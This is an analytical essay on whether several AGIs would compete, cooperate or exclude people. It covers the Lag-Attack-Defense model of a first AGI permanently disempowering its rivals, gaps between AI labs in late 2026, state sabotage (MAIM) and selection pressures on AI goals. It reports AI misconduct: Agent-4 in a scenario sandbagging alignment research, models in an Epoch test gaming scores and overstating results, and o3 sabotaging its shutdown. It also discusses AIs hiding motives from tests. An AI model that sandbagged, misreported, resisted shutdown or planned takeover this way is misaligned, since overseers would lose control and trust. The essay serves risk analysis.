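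Enforcing the deal also takes a lot of time and resources. The AIs need almost a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, inspectors shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut cables between the remaining chips to stop anyone from training a stronger AI. Enforcement like this reduces what a deal can save. In the earlier example, A and B would gain nothing from an agreement that took more than 20 units to enforce.

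Both scenarios are invented, so the deals in them are not evidence that real AGIs would behave this way. Steven, the main writer of the scenario with Consensus-1, tried one ending without it and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. Steven was unsure whether the problems reflected something about reality or a lack of imagination.

### Deals that leave people out

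One reader of Dai's post compared people's position among AGIs to that of the peoples whom Europeans colonised. European powers fought one another constantly, but they still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected protection from the treaties and laws that Europeans used with one another would have been disastrously wrong.

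The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is a clear example. European governments, the United States and the Ottoman Empire agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. The agreement reduced the risk of war among the colonisers and did little to protect the people who lived there.

The comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim about exclusion better than his claim that AGIs would act as one. European states never merged, and 30 years after the conference they were fighting one another in Africa as well as Europe. AGIs could similarly remain rivals and still agree to take what people own.

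The European powers did not fully cooperate, which gave some weaker states a chance to resist or bargain. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from European suppliers and defeated an Italian army in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, had to give up territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France both wanted a neutral country between their colonies. Both states already had governments and armies that could exploit European rivalries. People who had handed their factories and weapons to AGIs would have less to bargain with.

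### McCluskey's reply and other doubts

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, replied to Yudkowsky and to the more hopeful *Gaming the Future*. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two but can't tell which is closer to it. He suggests that AIs' advantage in cooperating might come from sending one another a detailed neural representation of an idea where a person would use a single word, or from agreeing on a price within seconds.

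McCluskey doubts that the first AGIs would cooperate well enough to merge. Evolution strongly favoured people who could understand other people, but developers will probably emphasise this skill less when they build AGIs. He shares the doubt about explicit utility functions, and adds that an AGI might deceive others about the code it was running or the data it was using. He therefore expects some delay before AGIs adopt anything close to a common goal, though he can't predict how long the delay would last or how much it would help people.

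Another critic argues that AIs will not suddenly go from cooperating badly to cooperating perfectly, so people may see the ability grow and have time to respond. This would be less reassuring if AGIs improved very quickly or, as in *AI 2027*, kept their cooperation secret.

*Gaming the Future* warns that a single AI with one goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. This seems to McCluskey like a weak obstacle to merging, because sharing a goal doesn't require everyone to follow one plan. Companies that give employees shares can often let them make more decisions, because everyone gains when the company does well. A merged AGI could likewise contain many parts that pursue the same goal by different methods.

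Verification could be a more serious obstacle. Nobody today can read a large neural network's goals from its parameters, and Yudkowsky himself stresses how little people understand about what happens inside these systems. Superintelligences might understand them much better, but each would be inspecting the work of another superintelligence that had a motive to hide things. *AI 2027* accepts that nobody can yet build a successor that reliably obeys a treaty, but assumes this will become easy once someone has solved alignment for superintelligences. Even in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will keep their bargain. AGIs that merged without solving this problem would be taking a large risk.

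If AGIs could make commitments that reliable, they could in principle make them to people too. People would not have to understand the code if an aligned AGI could check it for them, as Elara-3 does. People could also bargain early, while AGIs still depended on them for electricity and chips, and ask for a permanent share of whatever goal the AGIs later adopted. AGIs might break an ordinary promise once people had lost their bargaining power, but a commitment built into a merged successor could last. McCluskey thinks people may have enough influence to get some of their values into a shared goal, but he is nervous about relying on this.

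McCluskey also considers whether people could benefit from a merger without taking part in the negotiations. If they built a huge number of AGIs, each with a slightly mistaken version of human values, the mistakes might cancel out in the combined goal. This would require the mistakes to be unrelated and the AGIs to have similar bargaining power. He thinks it wildly optimistic to expect the mistakes to be mostly unrelated.

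Being able to include people in a deal would not give AGIs a reason to do so. A misaligned AGI would include them only if it gained something or had to avoid a threat, and it would try to wait until that threat had gone before making a deal with other AGIs. It would also have a reason to keep the techniques needed to include people secret, since people could use them to build an aligned AGI. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that seems likely to succeed, while secretly working out how to make its successor loyal to itself.

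## How large a lead the first AGI would have

Several AGIs can restrain one another, or divide the world between them, only if the first one has not already disabled the rest. Whether it could do that depends on how its lead compares with the time it would need to attack its rivals and the time they would need to protect themselves. A six-month lead is ample if an attack takes a week to prepare, but almost useless if it takes five years.

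### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model to make this comparison. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence ready. In their model, takeoff begins when an AGI comes into existence and ends once it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Bostrom used "takeoff" for the whole rise to superintelligence, but here it can end well before that.

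The model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long a takeoff lasts.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

Other differences affect the model's results by changing these times. For example, an AGI with few computers or no internet access would take longer to attack.

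The first AGI can strike once it has completed its takeoff and prepared its attack. The second starts later by the lag time, and then has to complete its own takeoff and prepare its defence. The first AGI therefore prevails if:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

A one-week takeoff and a ten-year takeoff lead to the same result if the lag is the same, because a slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally.

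Suppose the second AGI lags the first by 90 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. Counting from the end of the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes on day 30, but the second AGI's defence would not be ready until day 110, so the first AGI prevails. With the same lag, if an attack takes 200 days and a defence takes 60, the defence is ready on day 150, 50 days before the attack, and both AGIs survive.

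To survive, the second AGI has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by a margin larger than the lag between their takeoffs. It therefore always loses if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 40, for example, the defence would be ten days late even if both takeoffs had begun at the same moment, and any lag would make it later. The second AGI also always loses if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the attack arrives while it is still in takeoff.

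The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

1. The first AGI can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AGIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against a rival without a completed defence and always fails against a rival with one.
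6. There is only one round.
7. Each AGI decides without knowing what the other has decided.
8. The two cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

The model also assumes that both AGIs have the same takeoff time, and the cancellation depends on this. Suppose that the lag is 90 days, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 20, so that the first AGI wins by ten days. If the second AGI gets through takeoff 30 days faster, perhaps because its makers copied the leader's methods, its defence is ready on day 80 and it survives. The second AGI could also be slower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", where making an AGI safe also makes it somewhat less capable. An aligned AGI that started second might then fall even further behind.

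The fifth assumption explains why the model contradicts Bostrom, who expected a leader to pull away when takeoff speeds up near the end. In the model, a completed defence holds however capable the attacker has become, so a widening gap in ability doesn't matter. That seems too generous to defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later work could replace certainty with a probability, and one of the formulas they offer gives the leader's chance of winning as:

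C₁ᵐ ÷ (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower use in the conflict, and m sets how much an advantage in computing power affects the odds. A leader with twice the follower's computing power has a 67% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 89% chance if m is 3. With a formula like this, the shape of the takeoff matters again, because a leader that grew quickly during the lag would have more computing power to use in the conflict.

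### Turning the model into probabilities

Nobody knows the lag, attack or defence time in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses about them. One method is to assign a probability to each possible order of the three. Their example is someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack:

| Order, longest time first | Probability | Result |
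|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One AGI prevails |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One AGI prevails |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One AGI prevails |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One AGI prevails |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The probabilities of the four cases in which the leader is certain to win add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader could also win in the last two cases. For example, if an attack took 100 days, a second AGI that arrived 60 days after the first and needed 50 days to defend itself would be too late. The figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. Someone who thought attacks were slow, defences easy and lags short would get a much lower bound from the same table.

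The other method assumes that each time is normally distributed, with a given average and spread. One AGI is almost certain to prevail if the average lag is 60 days, the average attack time 6 days and the average defence time 3 days, but the probability falls to about 0.3% if those averages are 15, 30 and 3 days.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to be slower than attack, mainly because of research on computer security. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side can find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. If the defender finds and fixes 95 of them, the chance falls to 5%. Small efforts therefore favour the attacker, but very large ones may favour the defender, and an AGI might make a very large effort to defend its own existence.

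They also expect the lag to shrink as more developers join the race, because the gaps in ability between developers would be smaller. Sudden jumps in ability would lengthen the lag, since nobody could predict how long the second developer would take to make the same jump.

### When AGIs can choose

In later versions of the model, an AGI attacks only if it expects to gain. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when:

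p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking

Suppose an AGI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is better than 50%. If a failed attack is worth 55, because its rivals would barely retaliate, a chance of just over 11% is enough. If a failed attack is no worse than peace, any chance of winning is enough. The second AGI should nearly always prepare a defence, since the effort is a small loss compared with permanent defeat.

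Letting either AGI attack or defend changes little. If the leader is preparing a defence, an attack by the second AGI succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the time the leader needs to defend itself. With a lag of 90 days and an attack time of 30 days, the attack would succeed only if the leader needed more than 120 days. The second AGI would also be undefended while it prepared its attack, and the leader might strike first.

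Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more than the size of the lead. An AGI might think it is equally likely to be six months ahead or six months behind. If it is behind, an attack would probably fail, and preparing one would leave it vulnerable to the real leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that AGIs in this position would lean towards defence. This situation is realistic because developers keep much of their work private.

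Adding more AGIs also favours defence, because an AGI trying to be the sole survivor has to beat all the others. If it has a 92% chance against each rival and the results are independent, its chance of beating four is 72% and its chance of beating ten is 43%. But if the rivals all run on the same kind of computer with the same weaknesses, one method of attack might work against all of them.

These results suggest ways to make it more likely that several AGIs survive. Developers could find and fix weaknesses in their systems before takeoff, which would give each AGI a head start on its defence. People could limit the AGIs' access to resources. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the defence is ready on day 101 and the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready on day 126.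 People could also make a failed attack worse for the attacker or keep the AGIs unsure of one another's strength.

Keeping the AGIs unsure of one another's strength could backfire if they could bargain, because Fearon lists hidden strength among the reasons bargains fail. The model assumes that they can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that the leading AGI could not commit to sparing a weaker one that had made concessions, unless the leading AGI's makers had designed it to keep its promises.

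One reader of the draft objected that several AGIs bound by unbreakable agreements could survive and still act as one, which can't be seen from the model's count of survivors. He also expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because it could use its lead to gather information and resources instead of making one simple choice between attack and defence. Finally, he asked why the laboratory that built the unfriendly AGI would adopt any of the proposed safeguards. This is a good objection to safeguards that a developer has to build into its own system, such as goals that make total victory less attractive. It is a weaker objection to repairing software that everyone uses or limiting the supply of chips, because other people can do those things.

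The forum post *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* lists three conditions that would favour an early attack: offence is easier than defence, superior intelligence counts for more than superior material resources, and starting an attack takes few resources. These conditions probably hold, according to the post, but the argument for attacking early weakens if they fail and the most capable systems always stay close in capability. The material conditions matter because a leader that has to build factories before it can attack will need a long time to do so, however intelligent it is.

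### Gaps between developers in late 2026

The lag is the easiest of the three times to estimate, because AI companies already release competing systems that outsiders can test. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. The time it takes for an open-weight model to match the best private one shows roughly how soon an ability spreads beyond a few companies.

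On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models were behind private-weight models, using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available private-weight model had matched its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models had been two to six months behind at launch.

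The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the gap grew simply because a month passed. An average avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

The gap also varies by ability. It is wider for hacking, which may matter more than general ability in a contest between AGIs. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3, matched the leading private models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the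 gap has broadly held since July. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three of AISI's simulated networks for testing hacking.

Public tests may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

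The second AGI, however, would more likely come from another leading laboratory than from an open-weight developer, and the leading laboratories are much closer together. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model tied just below them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). No laboratory led the next by even a few months on this index.

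These comparisons cover only publicly available models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a competitor finishes an equally good model in July and releases it at once. The public would see a tie, although the first company had been six months ahead. If both companies held their models back for the same time, the gap between release dates would match the real lead, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

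In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies therefore had private systems that could make discoveries clearly useful to an attacker, and both had done so within "recent months". This counts against the idea that one laboratory is secretly far ahead of the other.

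But the episode is weak evidence about the exact lag. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies have named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two found the same weaknesses, or whether one was a week or several months ahead. The episode also shows that a laboratory can keep a powerful discovery private for some time, and a misaligned AGI that made a similar discovery would have no reason to tell anyone.

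### How attack and defence compare today

The same announcement gives some idea of how long a defence can take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer forms of cryptography, which do not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. They had originally planned to take several years. They intend to protect their most important systems sooner, but the full move will take months, even though both companies are rich and knew about the problem before almost everyone else. Other organisations will presumably take longer.

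An experiment by Epoch AI also supports this. When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download and that was less capable than the leading models. It produced working attacks against six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only a single click by the user.

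Taken alone, these cases suggest that defence is slower than attack, in which case, under the model, the first AGI would win regardless of its lead. But the Firefox attacks worked because of the delay in getting updates to millions of people. An AGI could repair its own software immediately, but it would have less control over the power stations and chip factories it relied on.

Breaking into a rival's computers is also far less than an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's sense, which must disempower the rival permanently. The rival's owners could restore it from an offline backup or train it again. To prevent this, the leader would have to destroy or control the backups, the hardware and perhaps the developers' ability to rebuild. That could take far longer than the break-in, so attack times might be long even if hacking is easy.

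### Whether AI research could widen the lead

A lead of a few months might grow once AIs did most AI research. The leader would have the best researchers as well as the best product, and could keep them for itself. In less than a year, a follower that started three months behind might be too far behind to catch up.

Existing models speed up some of this work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR, describes a trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

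If the leader had the same advantage over a follower in all of its research, its lead would grow quickly. A leader that began three months ahead would do as much work in the next six months as the follower could do in 10.8, so its lead would grow to 7.8 months of the follower's work. This almost certainly overstates the leader's gain. The trial was a small pilot on one well-defined programming task, and a company can't speed up a month-long training run by making its staff more productive. The follower's tools would also improve during those six months.

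Coming up with new methods is harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether a model could invent something as useful as a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper that introduced the method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to testing it.

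On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. Correcting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, and Sol seemed to have reached it by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated how good and original their results were. Their reasoning records show they knew the repeated runs would inflate the scores.

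Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training but still did not match its results, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. The dishonest reports also matter, because a laboratory that has to check everything its AI researchers produce will gain less speed from using those researchers.

The test covered only one discovery, and the laboratories may already have better private models. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe a similar trend and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The results show that AI research was not fully automated in the autumn of 2026, but they are weak evidence about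 2028.

Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid recent progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

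Mathematics may be a misleading comparison for AI research. A computer can check a proof with almost no computation, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. In AI research, checking an idea often requires a long training run, and a result can look good by chance, as it did in Epoch AI's test. If experiments remain the bottleneck, the laboratory with the most chips will gain more than the one with the smartest model. Patel's dates could still be right, but the lead would then grow only as fast as experiments and chip deliveries allow.

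The lead also depends on when automated research arrives. If it arrives within two years, several laboratories will probably still be within months of one another. By 2040 there could be dozens of serious competitors or only one, and today's gaps between laboratories would be little help in predicting which.

### Whether rival states would let a leader pull away

Other states might prevent a laboratory from widening its lead. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would have reason to fear that the rival would dominate it, or would lose control of the system and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would respond with sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

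A state trying to sabotage a rival's project might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs or damage its equipment. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such attacks are so much easier than building a superintelligence that no state could count on completing a bid for dominance. They recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond, and that companies build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

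In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, successful sabotage delays the leader. With a lag of 90 days, an attack time of 100 days and a defence time of 20 days, the leader wins because its attack is ready on day 100, ten days before the second AGI's defence. If a saboteur stops the leader's work for a month, the attack comes on day 130, 20 days after that defence is ready. If each side does equal damage to the other, the gap does not change.

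Sabotage also makes takeoff time matter again. Takeoff time cancelled out because nobody outside the contest could interfere during a takeoff. A state that can see a takeoff in progress has ten years to stop a ten-year takeoff, but it may learn about a one-week takeoff only after it has finished.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may come from a new algorithm that satellites can't detect. A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or bomb a harmless project by mistake. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford argues that the plan lacks the clarity that made nuclear deterrence work, since nobody has agreed what a state must not do, and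 nobody can be sure that an attack would stop a state from doing it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that states should draw the forbidden line earlier, at a stage that outsiders can observe, because they may have too little time to act if they wait until AIs are improving themselves. However, an earlier line would forbid more of ordinary AI development. Adam Khoja and Hendrycks defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives are worse.

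The critics' doubts about sabotage seem strongest when it is meant as a permanent solution. Data centres are large and need a lot of electricity, and a state does not need certainty to damage one. But a leader under threat could spread its work over many sites, bury them or keep spare copies of its models abroad. Bombing a nuclear-armed leader could also start the kind of war that the threat was meant to prevent. Sabotage might give a follower several more months to catch up without eliminating the lead.

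The threat of attack by a rival state would also do little against a lead that grew through ordinary business. RAND, a research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead in AGI that keeps growing because a country uses its AI widely, earns more from it and reinvests the money in better AI. Past a certain point, rivals can no longer catch up through policy or competition. No single event would look like a bid for domination, so a rival might never find the right moment to attack.

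The United States may already have what it needs for such a lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December, so this sevenfold advantage has not yet produced a long lead in model quality. It could matter much more when each side runs as many AI researchers as its chips allow.

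### How likely each outcome is

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not commit to a single probability, although their judgements about lag and computer security lean towards one AGI prevailing. Kokotajlo gave his figure of at least 30% for a slow takeoff before he corrected the argument behind it.

The measured gaps can at least replace one of the guesses. Suppose that the lag averages 90 days, which is about the distance between the best private-weight models and Kimi, and that a defence takes 60 days on average. Each has a standard deviation of 30 days. For attack time, which nobody has measured, the standard deviation is 60 days. The chance that the first of two AGIs prevails, if it attacks as soon as it can, is then:

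| Average attack time | Chance that one AGI prevails |
|---|---|
| 120 days | 66% |
| 180 days | 34% |
| 300 days | 2% |

If the lag averaged 180 days, which is closer to the gap in hacking ability, the middle figure would rise from 34% to 79%. A shorter lag, like the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, would lower all three figures, as would more rivals or an AGI that preferred to wait.

The largest unknown is still how long an attack on rival projects would take. Anyone who confidently predicts that the first AGI will have no rivals must believe it could permanently stop every other project within a few months, including those whose backups and computers it had not found. To be confident that several AGIs will survive, one has to rule this out, even for a system with abilities that no existing system has.

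## Whether different AI systems have different goals

Several surviving AGIs would be rivals only if their goals conflicted, and goals can differ without conflicting. An AGI that translates old books for a library and an AGI that schedules ships for a port could both work for years without conflict. Identical goals can also conflict, for example if two copies of an AGI each want to be in charge. Whether AGIs would compete therefore depends on where their goals come from and whom those goals serve.

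Developers try to give a model its goals through training, and users add more when they assign it work. The model also absorbs values from its training text, and competing developers train on much of the same text. Over many generations of AI, people will copy some systems and abandon others, which could spread motives that nobody chose.

### Goals that come from people

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no drive to compete for resources. An animal dies unless it keeps finding food and repairing its body. Natural selection removed the animals that did this badly, and the survivors inherited a drive to gather resources and keep others from taking them. A language model does none of this work, since technicians keep its electricity running, and if the power fails, the model just stops running.

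Heylighen argues that a model's goals come from whoever writes the prompt, and that its values come from human writing and from training on people's ratings of its answers. If a sentence begins "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue it with a word like "wrong", because human authors do. Heylighen expects AIs to become submissive, or even too eager to please, because people choose AIs that are useful to them.

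If Heylighen is right, two AGIs would not compete for their own sake, but they could still compete on behalf of their users. Two supermarkets could each tell a copy of the same model to win the other's customers, and two armies could each tell a copy to defeat the other army. Goals given by users can conflict as sharply as goals the AGIs have of their own.

Heylighen disputes the usual objection that an AGI would want resources and safety from rivals as instrumental goals, whatever its task. He replies that this assumes a machine with one fixed goal that searches through every possible means to it, which no computer could do. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible courses, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Animals and language models consider only the steps they have learned are relevant,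 and their values help them pick out those steps. For example, a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material. Heylighen therefore rejects the common assumption that any level of intelligence could go with any goal.

Planning can be effective without being exhaustive, even though these numbers show that exhaustive planning is impossible. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games. An AGI would not need to list every obstacle to notice a competitor that was about to take its electricity. Human writing also includes many examples of companies buying out their competitors and armies striking first, so a model that follows plausible human reasoning could arrive at the same plans.

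Heylighen gives a good reason to doubt that a model would resist shutdown just to survive, but it could still resist in order to finish a task. That may be why OpenAI's o3 model, which has no body to keep alive, sabotaged its own shutdown in Palisade Research's tests.

### Selection among competing systems

Competition might give AIs selfish motives even if nobody trained them to be selfish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes; web browsers, for example, changed and competed until Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out.

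Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions because companies and armies will want different AIs for different jobs, developers will base new systems on old ones, and customers will adopt some systems more than others. He imagines that most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. In this scenario, the second kind of agent has more options, so it earns more and other companies copy it.

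The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection changes a trait. If copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and number of copies ÷ average number of copies

The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI agents always obey the law and the other half break it when they expect to get away with it. Each lawful agent leaves one copy in the next generation, and each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 on average. The covariance is 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the rule-breakers' share rises by about 4.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. At the same copying rates, rule-breakers that began as 1% of the population would become the majority after 26 generations. Hendrycks thinks that many generations of AI could eventually pass within minutes.

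By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this. Selection for such behaviour would make the surviving AIs both more alike and more hostile. Male lions, for example, are rivals because they share a tendency to kill cubs fathered by other males. Hendrycks also counts favouring one's relatives as selfish, so copies of one AI might support each other against AIs of a different design.

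The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from breeding. Which traits spread depends on who selects and what they want. The same equation applies whether selection favors selfishness or gentleness. If customers drop agents that break the law, so that each rule-breaker leaves only 0.8 copies for every one a law-abiding agent leaves, the rule-breakers' share falls from 50% to 44.4% in one generation.

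Boudry and Friederich think AIs are still domesticated in this sense. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. Most animals also inherit traits only from their parents, but AI companies borrow improvements from one another, so AIs have no clearly separate family lines for selection to act on.

Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to choose AIs they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures that helped bankrupt Pan Am. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. They compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who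 sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

The comparison with dogs has a weakness. A breeder can see which dogs bite, but a developer who selects models with an imperfect test will keep some that have only learned to pass it. Hendrycks notes that an AI can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. An AI that understood the test could also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a selfish reason to deceive its developers must already be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. That is a fair point about the origin of selfishness, but it does not make a deceptive AI any less dangerous. Their reply also does not address rivalry that arises from instrumental goals, which they treat as a separate argument.

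Domesticated AIs could still be rivals. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could select the AIs that are best at attacking an enemy. Two hostile states would then deliberately produce opposed AIs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about "feral" AIs, which would copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

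### Shared mistakes and shared habits

If AIs' motives come partly from training data, models from different companies should have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On questions with three wrong answers, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

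Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Hendrycks expects varied AIs partly because a varied group makes better decisions. This finding weakens that reason, because a group gains little from variety if its members get the same questions wrong.

Similar mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. But models that make the same mistakes can still have different goals.

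Studies of how models write and read disagree about whether the models are converging. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported that different models gave such similar answers to open-ended questions that they formed an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) concludes that the effect is real but smaller than it appeared. The original study treated a similarity score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but two answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas.

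*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 of these measures and increased on 14 of those 21. Over the same period, individual models repeated themselves more.

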